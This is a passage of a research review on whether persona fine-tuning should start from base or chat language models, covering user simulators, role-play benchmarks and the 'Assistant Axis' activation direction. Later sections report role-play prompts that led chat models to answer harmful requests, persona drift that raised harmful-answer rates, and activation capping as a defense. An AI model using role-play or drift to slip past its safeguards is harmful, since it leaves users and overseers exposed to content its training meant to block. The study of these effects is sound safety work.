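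The base starts also had lower perplexity on real users' messages. On PRISM, a separate collection of 8,011 conversations, they reached 10.3 at 1B and 7.4 at 8B when given the intent, while the chat starts reached 18.5 and 27.3. At 8B, the chat start therefore gave real users' words roughly a quarter of the probability per token that the base start did. Before training, the 8B base model had slightly higher perplexity than the chat model, at 41 against 36.

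Naous and colleagues conclude that assistant models are harder to train to write like users. They suggest this is because the synthetic data used in post-training differ greatly from users' writing, while a base model's training text is mostly natural and therefore closer to it. Their experiment isolates the effect of the starting checkpoint well, since the data and training method stayed the same. The remaining assistant style can't just be a learned response to the marker that opens the assistant's turn, because the model writes after the *user's* marker, where chat models usually get little or no practice at writing.

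The published scores, however, come from one trained model per condition, so they don't show how much a second run would vary. A million examples also lowered the 8B chat start's perplexity surprisingly little, from 36 to 27. The shared training settings may have suited the base models better, which would account for part of the gap. Each update used 1,024 examples, so one pass through the data takes only about 1,000 updates, and the runs may have ended well before SFT would make both starts alike.

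### Fictional characters described in the prompt

In *OpenCharacter*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wanted a model that could play any character a user might invent. They took about 20,000 one-sentence descriptions and had GPT-4o expand each into a profile with a name, age, appearance, history and personality. For example, a description of a writer who documents a pioneer's influence became Eleanor Whitfield, a 42-year-old from Portland with rectangular glasses. They assigned three characters at random to each of 102,084 questions and instructions, and had a chat model write the characters' replies.

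They compared six recipes for this data. In two, a chat model rewrote existing assistant answers in the character's voice, and in the other four it wrote new answers. The recipes also differed in where the questions came from and in whether GPT-4o or LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct wrote the replies. They trained both the base and the chat version of LLaMA-3-8B on each recipe with SFT.

This differs from training Joost because the system prompt always describes the character, so the weights store the skill of playing whichever character it describes, rather than one persona. The test characters come from a separate benchmark, PersonaGym, which has 200 of them and uses GPT-4o to rate the replies from 1 to 5 on five criteria. Wang and colleagues tested all six recipes on a smaller version with one question for each character on each criterion, 1,000 in total.

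| Source of the training replies | Base start | Chat start | Overall gap | Gap in linguistic habits | Gap in persona consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, rewritten answers | 4.23 | 4.35 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| Llama 70B, rewritten answers | 4.21 | 4.37 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4o, new answers to synthetic questions | 4.53 | 4.60 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| Llama 70B, new answers to synthetic questions | 4.62 | 4.65 | 0.03 | 0.13 | −0.01 |
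| Llama 70B, new answers to older datasets' questions | 4.64 | 4.66 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Llama 70B, new answers to all questions | 4.61 | 4.66 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.04 |

The chat start scored higher with every recipe, but some of the gaps are tiny. If *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the standard deviations of the two models' scores over the 200 characters, the standard error of the gap is about

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s_1^2 + s_2^2}{200}}$$

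The standard deviations of the overall scores run from 0.23 to 0.32, which gives each gap a standard error of 0.02 to 0.03 if the two models' scores are treated as independent. The gaps of 0.12 and 0.16 are about four and five standard errors, and the gap of 0.07 is nearly three. The gap of 0.05 is borderline, and the gaps of 0.02 and 0.03 could easily be chance. The true error is probably somewhat smaller because both models played the same 200 characters, but this estimate leaves out any variation between training runs. The six recipes also overlap in their data and share the same test, so six results in the same direction are weaker evidence than six separate experiments would be.

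The chat start's largest consistent advantage is in linguistic habits, which measures whether the reply sounds like the character. The gap runs from 0.11 to 0.24, or roughly 1.7 to 2.9 standard errors. For persona consistency, no gap exceeds 1.6 standard errors. If assistant style were holding the chat start back, linguistic habits should be the first score to suffer, but the chat start scores higher on it than the base start does.

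Wang and colleagues ran the full benchmark of 10,000 questions on the last two recipes in the table. The recipe with the older datasets' questions scored 4.48 from the base start and 4.50 from the chat start. The recipe with all the questions scored 4.46 and 4.52. The standard error is about 0.014, so the second gap is unlikely to come from the choice of test questions, but it is only 0.06 on a five-point scale. On linguistic habits, the chat start led by 0.08 with the first recipe and 0.07 with the second.

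The gap between the two starting points is largest for the recipes that worked worst. Before any character training, the chat model scored 4.62 on the smaller benchmark. Training on GPT-4o's rewritten answers lowered its score to 4.35, while the base model trained on the same answers reached 4.23. The chat model seems to have kept some of its earlier role-playing skill. With the three best recipes, the training data covered roughly what the chat model could already do, and the two starts ended within 0.05 of each other. If this reading is right, the chat start's advantage is itself left over from the original chat model, and it raises the benchmark score.

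Wang and colleagues draw the simpler conclusion that general instruction training improves role-playing. Their experiment isolates the effect of the starting checkpoint within each recipe, but only for characters that the prompt describes. It can't show which checkpoint would make a better Joost once the prompt no longer mentions a cook.

### Smaller and less controlled comparisons

A third experiment is closer to Joost because it trains a model to imitate one particular person. In *Beyond Borrowed Histories* (2026), Zhu, Du and colleagues built simulators of five volunteers who had each chatted with fictional characters for about 1,000 turns. To choose a starting model, they used LoRA to train base and chat versions of two Qwen3.5 models on data from two of the volunteers (732 and 858 examples). A judge model then saw a real conversation and had to tell the volunteer's next message from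 the simulator's. A score of 0.5 means the judge picked the simulator's message half the time, as it would by guessing.

| Model | Judge | Base start | Chat start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | GPT-5.5 | 0.431 | 0.425 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Sonnet 4.6 | 0.475 | 0.425 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | GPT-5.5 | 0.363 | 0.467 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Sonnet 4.6 | 0.450 | 0.551 |

The chat models never fooled either judge before training. Training on fewer than 900 examples per person brought them close to 0.5, even though LoRA left all of the assistant's original weights unchanged. At 4B, starting from the base model worked as well as or slightly better than starting from the chat model. At 35B, starting from the chat model worked better with both judges.

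Each score is based on only 80 test messages, so the standard error of a difference is about 0.08 and none of these gaps is reliable. The experiment still rules out a large advantage for the base start at 35B. With GPT-5.5 as judge, the 95% range for the difference runs from 0.26 in favor of the chat start to 0.05 in favor of the base start. This is some evidence against the view of Kang and colleagues, who call using chat models to simulate human users a "misinformed default".

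The results of a fourth experiment fall between these. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) had nine open models imitate individual users of X, Bluesky and Reddit. The models wrote one-sentence replies to real posts, and the researchers trained a classifier to tell these from human replies. The nine included the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B, along with a Mistral base model and a Mistral chat model. The two Mistral models have different version numbers and may not be an exact pair.

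The base models were almost always the hardest to detect. In their best setups, the classifier was right about 75 to 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Fine-tuning helped the chat models more, and it made some base models easier to detect. By the end, the differences between models had shrunk considerably. This suggests that training removes much of the chat models' disadvantage. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the starting checkpoint after fine-tuning, because the best setup for a base model often left fine-tuning out. The fine-tuned models' prompts also included a description of the user, ten of the user's old replies and other retrieved posts.

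Later work on simulated chatbot users has often started from chat models without testing a base model. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained SFTUser from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on WildChat users' messages, then used it to simulate the user while training a new assistant. In a study with 283 participants, people preferred this assistant to the version from before this training 58% of the time, compared with 51% when the simulator was the same Qwen model only prompted to play a user. A user simulator trained from a chat model can evidently be useful, whatever traces of the assistant remain.

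In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) compared several of these simulators. They used a newer version of the detector from the 2025 experiment. They also checked each conversation for three faults: copying the intent word for word, repeating an earlier message, and switching from user to assistant partway through.

| Simulator | Starting checkpoint | Rated human by the detector (%) | Free of the three faults (%) |
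|---|---|---|---|
| UserLM-8B (Naous and colleagues) | Llama 3 8B, base | 40.2 | 47.6 |
| SFTUser-14B (Suh and colleagues) | Qwen2.5 14B, chat | 32.0 | 55.5 |
| UserLM-2.0-SFT (Gul and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 50.7 | 75.9 |
| Real users | – | 85.1 | 87.9 |

The first two rows show the same pattern as the 2025 experiment, in which the model trained from a base model sounded more human and the one trained from a chat model followed its instructions better. Both used data from the same version of WildChat, but the models differ in family and size. The third row breaks the pattern: Gul and colleagues copied the earlier SFT method but began from a chat model, and the result beat UserLM-8B, which began from a base model, on both measures.

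Their training data were newer and contained only conversations in which the user wrote at least twice. The test conversations came from the same collection, so the comparison can't show that the chat checkpoint was the better choice. It does show that other choices, such as which conversations to train on, can matter more than the starting checkpoint.

Gul and colleagues then trained the model further with reinforcement learning. They rewarded it when a small classifier, retrained every 25 steps to distinguish the model's messages from real ones, mistook its messages for real. Conversations with any of the three faults received no reward. The detector's score rose from 50.7 to 59.2, and 89.8% of conversations were free of the faults. But a classifier trained specifically to recognize this simulator detected it more easily than before, so new habits may have replaced some of the assistant's.

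### Does PersonaFactory allow a comparison?

In *PersonaFactory*, Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) fine-tuned two base models from different families, Llama-3.1-8B and Apertus-8B, on the same persona data. Because neither started as a chat model, the experiment does not compare the two starting points, and any difference between the models could come from their pretraining. The results also include the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B as its developer released it, without training on the persona data. A judge model preferred one of the fine-tuned Llama models to this chat model in 79% of comparisons, or 69% after a correction for length. That result does not separate the effect of the persona data from the effect of the starting checkpoint.

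The personas also have a different purpose. The dataset contains existing conversations in which the user's side has been rewritten in the style of invented users, with new assistant replies written by chat models to match. The fine-tuned model remains an assistant that adapts to the person it is talking to.

The experiment still shows how much assistant style can enter through the data. Doan and colleagues prepared three versions of the same 100,000 conversations, with identical user messages. Chat models wrote the assistant's replies. They had no special instructions for the first version, a description of the user for the second, and both that description and a response style to follow for the third.

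| Training replies | Llama: median words | Llama: replies with headers | Apertus: median words | Apertus: replies with headers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 497 | 71.5% | 666 | 75.1% |
| Description of the user | 195 | 12.9% | 293 | 10.2% |
| Description of the user and a response style | 210 | 8.2% | 299 | 7.4% |

A base model trained on the first version put headers in almost three-quarters of its replies, while the released Llama chat model did so in only 6.5%. The base model had learned the habits of the chat models that wrote its training data. Each version had only one training run, but the effect is large and appears in both model families. A developer who starts Joost from a base model and has a chat model write his lines may therefore reintroduce the assistant's habits through the data.

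### Why the results differ

The two main experiments measured different things. Naous and colleagues used a detector that reacts mainly to assistant prose, while Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o as a judge, a chat model that may score such prose highly. Suppose one version of Joost answers the bread question with "Ahoy! After thirty years at sea, let me share three trusty ways to keep your loaves fresh," followed by a list. Another version says, "Freeze it. Bake every second day." The detector would probably rate the second as more human. A judge looking for the speech of a ship's cook might prefer the first because it shows the role more obviously. A persona trained from a chat model could therefore keep more assistant style and still get the higher role-playing score.

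The personas also differed in how much they resembled the assistant. A chatbot's user is almost its opposite, since the user asks questions, leaves out details and decides when to stop. The characters in *OpenCharacter* answer questions, often at length, and their system prompt begins "You are an AI character" and ends with an instruction to be "helpful and harmless". Those examples fit an assistant playing a role, so training on them puts little pressure on the model to make the assistant less likely. For the same reason, a model trained from the base start has little chance to do better on the benchmark by having less of the assistant in it.

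The source of the data probably matters too. Real people wrote the messages in WildChat, so they should be closer to what a base model already produces, while the replies in *OpenCharacter* should be closer to a chat model's output because chat models wrote them all. The PersonaFactory result suggests that a base model trained on those replies would pick up assistant style anyway.

A rough comparison across the six recipes doesn't support a narrower version of this explanation, which is that the chat start did well because a larger model from its own family wrote most of the replies. The chat start's lead was larger with Llama's replies than with GPT-4o's among the rewritten answers (0.16 against 0.12), but smaller among the new answers to synthetic questions (0.03 against 0.07).

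A chat model also brings skills from post-training. *Intern-S1* (2025), a report on a scientific AI model, compared base and chat starts on tasks unrelated to personas. Its explanation is that a chat start does better when post-training has added a new skill the task needs, as it may have for coding. When post-training has only brought out abilities the base model already had, the two starts end up similar.

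Playing a character from a description depends on following instructions, a skill that post-training develops. The two main experiments agree on this point, since the models that Naous and colleagues fine-tuned from a chat model also kept to the intent in their prompt better than those that started from a base model. They also tended to copy from the prompt, which is a fault in a simulated user but might help a character seem recognizable to a judge who has read the same description.

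Any advantage of starting from a chat model may shrink with training. *Training LLMs with Reinforcement Learning for Intent-Aware Personalized Question Answering* (2026) trained base and chat models to adapt their answers to the person asking. The chat models learned faster, but the gap gradually narrowed, and the base models finished only modestly behind. The models in that study don't take on a persona, so the result applies to Joost only by analogy.

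A related study, *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks* (2026), suggests that post-training doesn't remove a model's capacity for personas. It brought out personas by removing parts of a network, without further training. On a test of wealth-seeking, its two main methods scored 70.5% and 65.0% with the chat version of Llama 2 13B, and 66.0% and 64.5% with the base version. The paper presents this as evidence that post-training mainly changes surface behavior, such as formatting and helpfulness, and leaves the features behind different personas largely intact. That would fit a persona fine-tuned on a chat model playing its role well, but in an assistant's style.

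These explanations don't account for the result of Zhu and colleagues' experiment. The volunteers were real people writing on the user's side of a conversation, so starting from the base model should have had a clear advantage, but it didn't. The test may have been too small to show one. Newer base models may also be closer to chat models than the Llama models of 2024 were, because some developers, such as the Olmo 3 team, now include instruction data in pretraining. If Qwen's developers do the same, the two starting checkpoints would differ less, but this is a guess.

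Neither main experiment counted stock assistant phrases such as "As an AI language model". In the WildChat data, these phrases occur in the assistant's messages, which the simulated user reads but isn't trained to write. The detector score can't show whether the simulator trained from the chat model wrote them anyway. In *OpenCharacter*, a character that calls itself an AI doesn't contradict its system prompt.

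Because Wang and colleagues released their characters and dialogues, another team could fine-tune both the base model and the chat model on them again and answer part of this question fairly cheaply. The team would need to run the replies through an AI-text detector, count the stock phrases and ask each character whether it is an AI. The system prompt should say that the character is a person, because otherwise a model that says it is an AI would be answering correctly.

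## What released pairs of base and chat models show

Several studies compare a base model with the chat version its developer released, without training a persona into either. They measure how far apart the two models are, and so how far persona training would have to move a chat model. They can't show how much of that distance would remain afterward.

### Predicting people's choices

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models predict what people do in psychology experiments. Its dataset, Psych-201, contains transcripts from 208,021 participants, with almost 26 million responses. Each transcript records everything one participant read and did. In one experiment, people pressed one key if a string of letters was an English word and another if it wasn't. One participant accepted "bloodshed" but rejected "seaplane".

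A model's score is the negative log of the probability it gave to the participant's response, so lower is better. If a participant mistakenly answers that "seaplane" is not a word, a model that gave that answer almost no probability scores worse than one that allowed for occasional mistakes.

Binz and colleagues compared base and post-trained versions of Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 models. The base version did better in almost every direct comparison. They report the gaps as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores. The average *d* was 0.11 for instruction-tuned models, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models trained to handle images. By the usual convention, 0.2 is a small effect, so these average losses are very small.

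Binz and colleagues gave both versions of each model the same transcripts without a chat template, so this comparison isolates the effect of post-training well. Adding the template made the chat models worse, especially in the Qwen3 family, so some of the assistant's behavior may depend on the template's markers. If so, a Joost trained from a chat model might sound less like an assistant with plain speaker labels than with the template, but Binz and colleagues trained no personas and so didn't test this.

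In experiments with a fixed set of choices, the chat models' favorite answer matched the participant's answer less often than the base models' did. Overconfidence alone can't explain this, because it would leave the favorite answer unchanged. Post-training had changed which answers the models favored, and a developer can't undo that by making the output more random.

The gap has also grown in newer models. The average *d* for instruction-tuned Qwen models rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models kept improving. This suggests that a recent chat model has more assistant behavior to remove than the Llama 3 models used in most of the persona experiments. But Zhu and colleagues' small experiment with Qwen3.5 found no reliable advantage to starting from the base model.

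Adding a participant's age, nationality, education and similar details to the prompt made almost no difference for either kind of model, with effects between −0.02 and 0.02. Evidently, a short description doesn't turn even a base model into a particular person. Fine-tuning did help, as Centaur, a model trained on an earlier part of the dataset, predicted responses in new kinds of experiment better, with an average *d* of 0.28. That gain is more than twice the average loss from instruction tuning, but without a second Centaur trained from the other checkpoint, it doesn't show whether a base or chat model is the better starting point.

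### Predicting people's words

Kang and colleagues ran a similar comparison on conversation. They took dialogues from five collections, removed one person's next message and had each model write eight replacements. They also measured each model's perplexity on the original message.

They used MAUVE to compare whole sets of messages. It converts each text into a vector, groups the vectors into clusters and compares how often human and model texts fall into each cluster. A score near 1 means the two sets are almost indistinguishable. The score drops when a model writes things people rarely write or leaves out things they do write.

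| Model | Perplexity on Reddit comments: base | Chat | MAUVE on Reddit: base | Chat | MAUVE on WildChat: base | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.2 | 23.2 | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 10.7 | 13.4 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14.7 | 36.8 | 0.96 | 0.41 | 0.96 | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 12.9 | 32.2 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3 8B | 14.5 | 129.9 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.85 |
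| Qwen3 14B | 13.3 | 86.0 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.87 |

The base model did better in every row. The chat models also predicted their own text far better than people's. The chat version of Qwen2.5 14B had a perplexity of 2.8 on its own Reddit comments and 32.2 on real ones, while the base version's perplexities were 16.5 and 12.9. The chat models also repeated themselves more. Out of eight replacements, they wrote the equivalent of 3.3 to 5.1 comments with distinct meanings, compared with 6.2 to 6.5 for the base models.

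The models in these pairs differ in their prompts as well as their post-training. Kang and colleagues had the base models continue the transcript, but instructed the chat models to reply as the user. Prompt format can matter a lot. In tests by Naous and colleagues, the Llama 3 8B base model, with no further training, predicted users' messages much worse than its chat version did. With Kang and colleagues' plain transcripts, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B did slightly better than the chat version on messages from the same source (perplexity 4.3 against 5.3).

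The evidence in the table is mixed on whether the gap is widening. Qwen3's chat versions are much further from people than Qwen2.5's by perplexity, which matches the psychology experiments, but much closer by MAUVE on WildChat. Perplexity rises sharply when a model gives a very low probability to a word that a person then uses, while MAUVE scores only the text the model itself writes. But on the two collections of task-oriented dialogue, Qwen3 14B's chat version was further from people than Qwen2.5 14B's by MAUVE too.

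Chat models did best where the speaker had a clear task. In MultiWOZ, people with a written goal ask for restaurants, hotels and sights in Cambridge. Kang and colleagues labeled each message by what it did, such as giving information, making a request or saying thanks. In three of the six pairs, the chat version's proportions of these acts were closer to people's than the base version's were. The chat versions' advantage mostly disappeared when they compared sequences of three acts, which depend on the order of the conversation.

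Chat models also sounded like assistants when they played the user in DialOp, a task in which a person with a private list of preferences plans a trip with a partner. When the partner opened with a greeting and asked how they were, the real user answered, "Great, I'm alright! Thanks," while a chat model replied that it was in town for the day and wanted COVID-friendly places with outdoor seating. Chat models mentioned 2.8 to 6.6 preferences per message on average, compared with 0.9 to 1.2 for base models and 0.9 for people. A chat-based Joost might mention his thirty years at sea in every reply if a prompt described them. The simulated users that Naous and colleagues trained from chat models also copied more from their prompts, so this habit can survive fine-tuning.

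Kang and colleagues also had a base model write several candidate messages and a chat model choose one without changing it. With Mistral's base model writing and the chat version of Qwen3 14B choosing, the MAUVE score on Reddit was 0.93, compared with 0.73 when the same chat model did both. The assistant's habits therefore came mainly from the writing step, and a chat model could still judge which reply fitted the conversation.

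### Emulating opinions and estimating them

*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) reports that post-training makes models better at one kind of simulation and worse at another. In emulation, a model answers a survey question many times as individual members of a group, and the researchers count the answers. In estimation, the model directly states what percentage of the group would choose each answer.

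They tested three pairs of models on 59 questions about economics from a Pew survey of Americans. They asked about the population as a whole and about six groups, such as Republicans, Protestants and people with high incomes. For emulation, the models gave free-text answers in an interview, and a judge model matched each one to a survey option. The error is the total variation distance between the real shares *p* and the model's shares *q*:

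$$\mathrm{TVD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i}|p_i - q_i|$$

If 40, 30, 20 and 10% of people choose the four answers to a question, a model that gives the first answer 90% of the time and the second 10% has an error of 0.5. A model that picks at random has an error of 0.2, so a model that nearly always gives the most popular answer can do worse than random.

| Model pair | Emulation error: base | Chat | Estimation error: base | Chat |
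|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

The base models were better emulators for all three pairs and all seven populations. The chat models were better estimators at the two larger sizes, while the 7B pair was almost tied. An even spread of answers had an error of 0.271 by total variation distance, so by this measure the base models were hardly better at emulation than an uninformed guess. They beat the even spread in 11 of 21 comparisons by total variation distance, and in 20 of 21 by a second measure that penalizes a wrong answer less if it is next to the right one on the scale.

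Differences between groups were about 70% as large in the base models' answers as in the real survey, and about twice as large in the chat models' answers, which suggests that the chat models were stereotyping. The chat models' answers also repeated each other's wording 8 to 14 times as much as the base models' answers did, even though Grief-Albert and colleagues had set the chat models to use more randomness.

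They suggest that the chat model is still an assistant and imitates the group the way an assistant would, just as Joost might be an assistant playing a cook. A simpler explanation is that post-training makes all of a model's output less varied, whatever character it is playing. The survey results fit both explanations.

The lack of variety matters more for some personas than for others. A developer simulating a thousand customers needs them to disagree in realistic proportions. But Joost is one man with firm opinions, and he should give much the same answer about wasted bread every time. A chat model's consistency might even help in his case, if training can replace the assistant's opinions and phrasing with his.

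### Advice from four checkpoints of one model

Whether post-training appears to make replies less varied can depend on which model judges them. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), Kumar, Vold and colleagues had four checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B give advice on 1,652 personal situations. Three judge models sorted the replies into five "advisory personas". "Persona" here means only the approach taken in a single reply, and the model does not take on a name or history.

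A Healer comforts people and supports their ability to decide for themselves, while an Enabler comforts them without doing so. A Stoic challenges people constructively, and a Doomer does it harshly and offers no way forward. A Technician gives neutral, practical help. To measure variety, Kumar and colleagues calculated the effective number of personas from the share *p* of each one:

$$N_{\mathrm{eff}} = \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{5} p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

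It is 5 if all five personas are equally common and 1 if every reply has the same one.

| Measure | Judge | Base | After SFT | After DPO | Final chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective number of personas | GPT-5.4-nano | 3.73 | 2.35 | 2.10 | 2.33 |
| | Gemma 4 31B | 2.48 | 2.81 | 2.99 | 3.01 |
| | Qwen3.5 27B | 2.72 | 2.79 | 3.01 | 3.05 |
| Share of Healer replies | GPT-5.4-nano | 26.9% | 70.2% | 78.2% | 74.0% |
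| | Gemma 4 31B | 4.4% | 27.0% | 43.0% | 37.2% |
| | Qwen3.5 27B | 5.5% | 24.8% | 46.4% | 40.3% |

Post-training removed much of the model's variety by GPT-5.4-nano's labels, but added some by the other two judges' labels. The main difference is in how the judges separate Healer from Enabler. Gemma labeled 72% of the base model's replies Enabler, so the base model already looked narrow, while GPT-5.4-nano gave only 41% that label. On a set of replies written by people, these two judges gave the same label just 47% of the time.

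All three judges agree that the Healer share rose, and SFT accounts for much of the rise. Counting Healer and Enabler together avoids the disputed boundary between them, and the combined share of comforting replies rises from 68 to 89% with GPT-5.4-nano as judge, from 77 to 84% with Gemma and from 70 to 81% with Qwen. Post-training made the model more reassuring, but whether it made the replies less varied overall is uncertain. The prompts also differed, since the base model continued a plain question-and-answer format and the other checkpoints used their chat templates.

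Kumar and colleagues also fine-tuned the final chat model, using LoRA on 6,610 situations paired with advice written by people on Reddit and elsewhere. With GPT-5.4-nano as the judge, the Healer share fell from 74% to 22%, below the 42% in the human replies, and the effective number of personas rose from 2.33 to 4.22. The Healer share also fell sharply under the other two judges. The chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B changed similarly.

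A few thousand examples were thus enough to replace the assistant's usual approach on the kind of question they covered. But in a study with 178 participants, people ranked the three models trained on human replies above the original chat model only about a quarter of the time. The models had picked up harshness and poor advice from their training text along with its variety. Kumar and colleagues didn't fine-tune the base checkpoint, so they can't say whether it would have learned the human approach more easily or with fewer of these faults.

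### Building the Assistant Axis

The studies described so far cover only what models write or predict. Lu and colleagues looked at a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes each token. They searched the activations of the chat models Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B for a direction that separates the assistant from other characters.

The researchers started with 275 roles, including editor, jester, ghost and hive. They wrote five system prompts for each role, and the model answered the same 240 questions under each prompt, giving 1,200 answers per role. They included a question about how the speaker views people who take credit for others' work, since different characters should answer it differently. The model also answered the questions as itself.

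A judge model removed the answers in which the model hadn't taken on the role and sorted the rest into full and partial role-play. For each role, Lu and colleagues then averaged the activations over all the tokens of the remaining answers, usually at a middle layer. The resulting vector, a long list of numbers, represents how the model behaves internally when it plays that role.

They next applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The most important direction had assistant-like roles such as consultant, reviewer and analyst at one end, and roles such as bard, ghost and hermit at the other. Roles lined up along it very similarly in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. The models' ordinary assistant answers were almost at one end of this direction, but nearer the middle of the other main directions.

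The Assistant Axis itself is a simple difference between two averages:

$$v = \bar{a}_{\mathrm{assistant}} - \bar{a}_{\mathrm{roles}}$$

Here $\bar{a}_{\mathrm{assistant}}$ is the average activation when the model answers as itself, and $\bar{a}_{\mathrm{roles}}$ is the average of the vectors for full role-play. At the middle layer, this axis and the main component had a cosine similarity above 0.71, where 1 means identical directions.

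A position on the axis is a single number, so it can't capture everything about a character. In Gemma, a second direction runs from informal roles, with chef and bartender at the extreme, to systematic ones such as theorist. Joost could move away from the assistant along the axis and still be wrong on this second direction. Lu and colleagues also caution that parts of the assistant may not form a straight line in activation space, or may be in the weights without showing up in the activations.

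### Moving a model along the axis

Steering tests whether a direction affects behavior. While the model writes, the experimenter adds a multiple of *v* to its activations at every token. A positive multiple moves the model towards the assistant, and a negative one moves it away.

Lu and colleagues tested 50 roles, such as lawyer and debugger, that the models normally play without giving up their AI identity. They steered the models away from the assistant and asked questions such as "What is your name?" As a debugger, Qwen normally answered that it was Qwen, a language model. With moderate steering, it answered that it was Alex Carter, a software developer with more than ten years of experience. With strong steering, it wrote about praying to the god of the code.

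Of the three models, Qwen was the most likely to invent a human life, Gemma more often took on nonhuman characters, and Llama did both about equally. With extreme steering, Llama and Gemma became theatrical and mystical. Steering a model away from the assistant makes other characters more likely but doesn't select the right one, so a developer who wants a curt ship's cook would still need to train or prompt for him.

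Steering towards the assistant had the opposite effect. Lu and colleagues used 1,100 prompts that ask a model to play someone who would comply with harmful requests. Without steering, these prompts produced harmful answers 65 to 89% of the time. Steering towards the assistant greatly reduced that rate, usually because the model still engaged with the request but gave a harmless answer.

### The same directions in base models

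Lu and colleagues repeated part of the analysis on the published base version of Gemma 2 27B. They gave the base model the chat model's answers and recorded its activations. The main directions in those activations were nearly identical to the chat model's. Pretraining had therefore already taught the base model to distinguish these characters in much the same way.

Some similarity was likely because both models processed the same text. The result shows that the base model recognizes the characters when it reads them, but not how often it would write as each one, which is what the assistant prior measures.

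A steering test came closer to answering that question. Lu and colleagues took the axes from two chat models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, and added them to the corresponding base models. The base models then continued phrases such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as", producing 400 continuations at each steering strength. With steering towards the assistant, more of the speakers in these continuations were therapists and consultants, fewer had a spiritual or religious purpose, and the speakers were more agreeable.

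The axis could thus make a base model write as a helpful professional without any post-training. Lu and colleagues conclude that the chat model's assistant is built mainly from such human characters and acquires the idea of being an AI later. If they are right, fine-tuning Joost to say that he is human might remove the idea of being an AI but leave the consultant, so that he would claim to be a cook and still write like an advice column.

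### Drift away from the assistant

Chat models also move away from the assistant persona without any persona training. Lu and colleagues had three other models act as users and talk to each chat model for up to 15 turns. They ran 100 conversations on each of four subjects: coding, writing, personal problems that people take to therapy, and the nature of AI. The chat models had no system prompt, so they started as ordinary assistants.

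All three chat models stayed close to the assistant in conversations about coding and writing, but moved steadily away from it in conversations about personal problems and the nature of AI. This happened with all three simulated users. A chat model therefore doesn't always return to the assistant when a conversation goes on long enough.

The user's latest message mattered most. Its content explained 53 to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the reply moved from the previous one. Requests for checklists, technical explanations, edits and practical instructions kept the model near the assistant. Emotional disclosures, requests for a particular literary voice and demands that the model describe its own experience moved it away.

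In one conversation, a prompt told Qwen to play an information broker who helps with insider trading, which took it far from the assistant. A question about the broker's background moved it further away. It moved back when the user asked for ordinary explanations, such as how a hobby trader should research investments. Once it was close to the assistant again, it refused a request about obtaining a fake passport in half of the repeated runs, though it had answered earlier unethical requests every time.

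A passenger who confides in Joost late at night might keep him in character, while even a routine request for a checklist of galley supplies might bring the assistant back. This also matches the odds calculation for two speakers. But Lu and colleagues measured the movement in unmodified chat models, and persona fine-tuning could change which messages have these effects.

In a test on Qwen, the further a role had taken the model from the assistant, the more often it also answered a harmful question in the next turn. The correlation was moderate across the three models (0.39 to 0.52) because the role itself matters. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon role produced more harmful answers.

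To prevent drift, Lu and colleagues set a lower limit τ on the model's position along the axis. If the activation *h* falls below the limit, their method moves it back up:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

The term ⟨*h*,*v*⟩ is the activation's position on the axis. If it is already above τ, the formula changes nothing. Applying this lower limit to several layers at once cut harmful answers to the role-play prompts by nearly 60% without lowering the combined score on four tests of ability. An upper limit could in principle keep Joost from returning to the assistant, but the researchers didn't test one on a persona.

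### Bringing out personas by removing weights

The pruning experiment in *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks* provides another internal comparison. It runs a small set of texts typical of a persona through the model and records how strongly each input to a layer responds. It scores each weight as its size times the strength of that response, then sets the lowest-scoring weights to zero. For two opposite personas, a "contrastive" version keeps the weights whose inputs respond most differently to the two.

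On the wealth-seeking test, the chat version of Llama 2 13B scored 0.5 to 5 points higher than the base version with all four variants of the method. All the scores are multiples of 0.5%, which suggests the test had 200 questions. In that case, the standard error of the difference is almost 5 points, so none of the gaps is good evidence that the chat model is better.

The chat model's scores still fit the paper's view that post-training leaves other personas largely intact. The comparison covers only one trait in one model from 2023, but Lu and colleagues also found that their chat models could play hundreds of characters when prompted.

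### Is a base model a neutral start?

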